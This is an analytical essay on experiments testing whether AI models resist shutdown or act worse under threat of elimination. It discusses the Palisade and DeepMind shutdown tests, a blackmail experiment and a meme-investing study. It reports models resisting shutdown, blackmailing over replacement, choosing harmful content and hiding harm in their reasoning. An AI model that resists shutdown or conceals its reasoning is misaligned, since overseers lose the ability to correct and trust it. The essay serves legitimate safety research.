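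According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced resistance to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when told to allow shutdown even if it interrupted the task, and in 2% when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

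Thorstad doesn't find the first result surprising. The researchers had told the models to finish a task and had given them no reason to think that the shutdown was anything more than an interruption. He has four reasons for doubting that the experiment shows we will struggle to shut down dangerous AI:

1. The task was harmless, so we can't tell whether the models would have resisted if carrying on meant a catastrophe.
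2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. Most of the difficulty came from one model of the 13, Grok 4, which people already thought unusually unsafe.
4. Clearer instructions could remove the resistance altogether.

The third point makes the other models look slightly better than they were, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted nearly every time until someone told them not to. The fourth point is the most relevant to whether models value survival. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested three leading models and told them exactly how to comply, which was to keep requesting problems until the script ran. None of the models resisted after that.

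They also told the model that it was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it, and that it would be wiped out. Again the resistance disappeared. A model with a strong wish to survive should have resisted more. The result fits a model that was trying to do what its instructions seemed to require, but had been unsure whether the maths problems or the shutdown took priority.

This seems to contradict the blackmail experiment, in which the threat of replacement was enough by itself. But in that experiment the model learned of the plan to replace it from other people's emails, and nobody asked it to accept the plan. An example from Thorstad may help explain the difference. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when he asks. The dog's preference depends on whether he has asked. A model may likewise prefer to finish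 its task if nobody says otherwise, and prefer to stop if someone clearly tells it to.

An agent with all the dog's preferences reversed, including the last one, would leave the disgusting thing alone until someone told it to drop it, and then eat it. Developers would notice this as soon as they tested the agent, unless it was patient enough to hide the behaviour. Reversing only the goal of the task is different, because two models with opposite tasks could be equally willing to stop when asked.

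### Threatened investors

A later experiment, *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), varied the threat while keeping the task the same. It asked ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to act as investors in internet memes. In each round a model read about a real event, chose one of several memes that varied in how harmful they were, and posted it to a simulated online community. Popular memes earned points, but the researchers told the models that harmful memes might be removed. In one condition the models were under little pressure, and in the other a model had to reach a target to stay in the market.

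All ten models chose harmful memes more often under the threat of elimination, by 15 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 39% to 61%. The increase appeared in the first round, so it was not a reaction to losses. The models also became less open about choosing harmful memes. When GPT-5.1 chose one, its reasoning mentioned some harm or risk every time without the threat, but only 43% of the time under it.

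This may not be a survival drive. Sakib and colleagues removed the models' own stake by asking three of them to advise a client on the same events instead of investing for themselves. The models mentioned harm more often, but recommended harmful memes 9 points more often than they had chosen them for themselves. So a stake in the outcome may affect how a model describes its choice, but the models made harmful choices without one. They may just have expected offensive memes to be profitable, and pursued the target they had been given.

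The threat of elimination didn't reliably make the models better investors. Returns fell for six of the ten models, and GPT-5.1's dropped from 351 to 55 on the study's scale. When agents competed directly, the more ethical ones finished higher overall. If a market copied the most profitable agents, selection might therefore work against the behaviour that the threat produced.

### A goal and its exact negation

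None of these experiments gave some agents a goal and others its exact opposite. Willis and colleagues compared selfish agents with public-spirited ones, but a selfish agent is mostly indifferent to the group rather than hostile to it. Lynch and colleagues gave a model a goal that conflicted with its employer's, for instance by telling it to serve American interests while the company turned its attention abroad. The exact opposite of that goal would be to damage American interests, which the company was not trying to do.

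Negating the task in an existing test would not be enough. In the Palisade experiment, the negated task would be to answer as few problems as possible. A model with that task would do best to shut down, like the paperclip minimiser that couldn't destroy any paperclips. A difference between models given the original task and models given the negated one would then come from the task, and would not be evidence about whether models value their survival.

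A fairer test would use a quantity that agents can raise or lower. For example, researchers could ask some agents to bring as many cars as possible into a city centre and others to keep out as many as possible. They would tell both groups that shutdown would leave traffic halfway between the highest and lowest levels the agents could achieve. If shutdown left traffic near one end of that range, the two groups would have unequal reasons to take risks, like the earlier agents for which shutdown was worth 0.9 and 0.1.

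If the agents understood this and cared only about traffic, both groups should resist shutdown about equally often. If one group resisted more, the agents might be acting on opinions about cars from pretraining. The researchers could then repeat the test with a successor that would pursue the same goal just as well. Any remaining resistance would need another explanation, such as a preference for staying in operation or confusion about the instructions. They could check for confusion by telling the agents exactly how to comply, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did.
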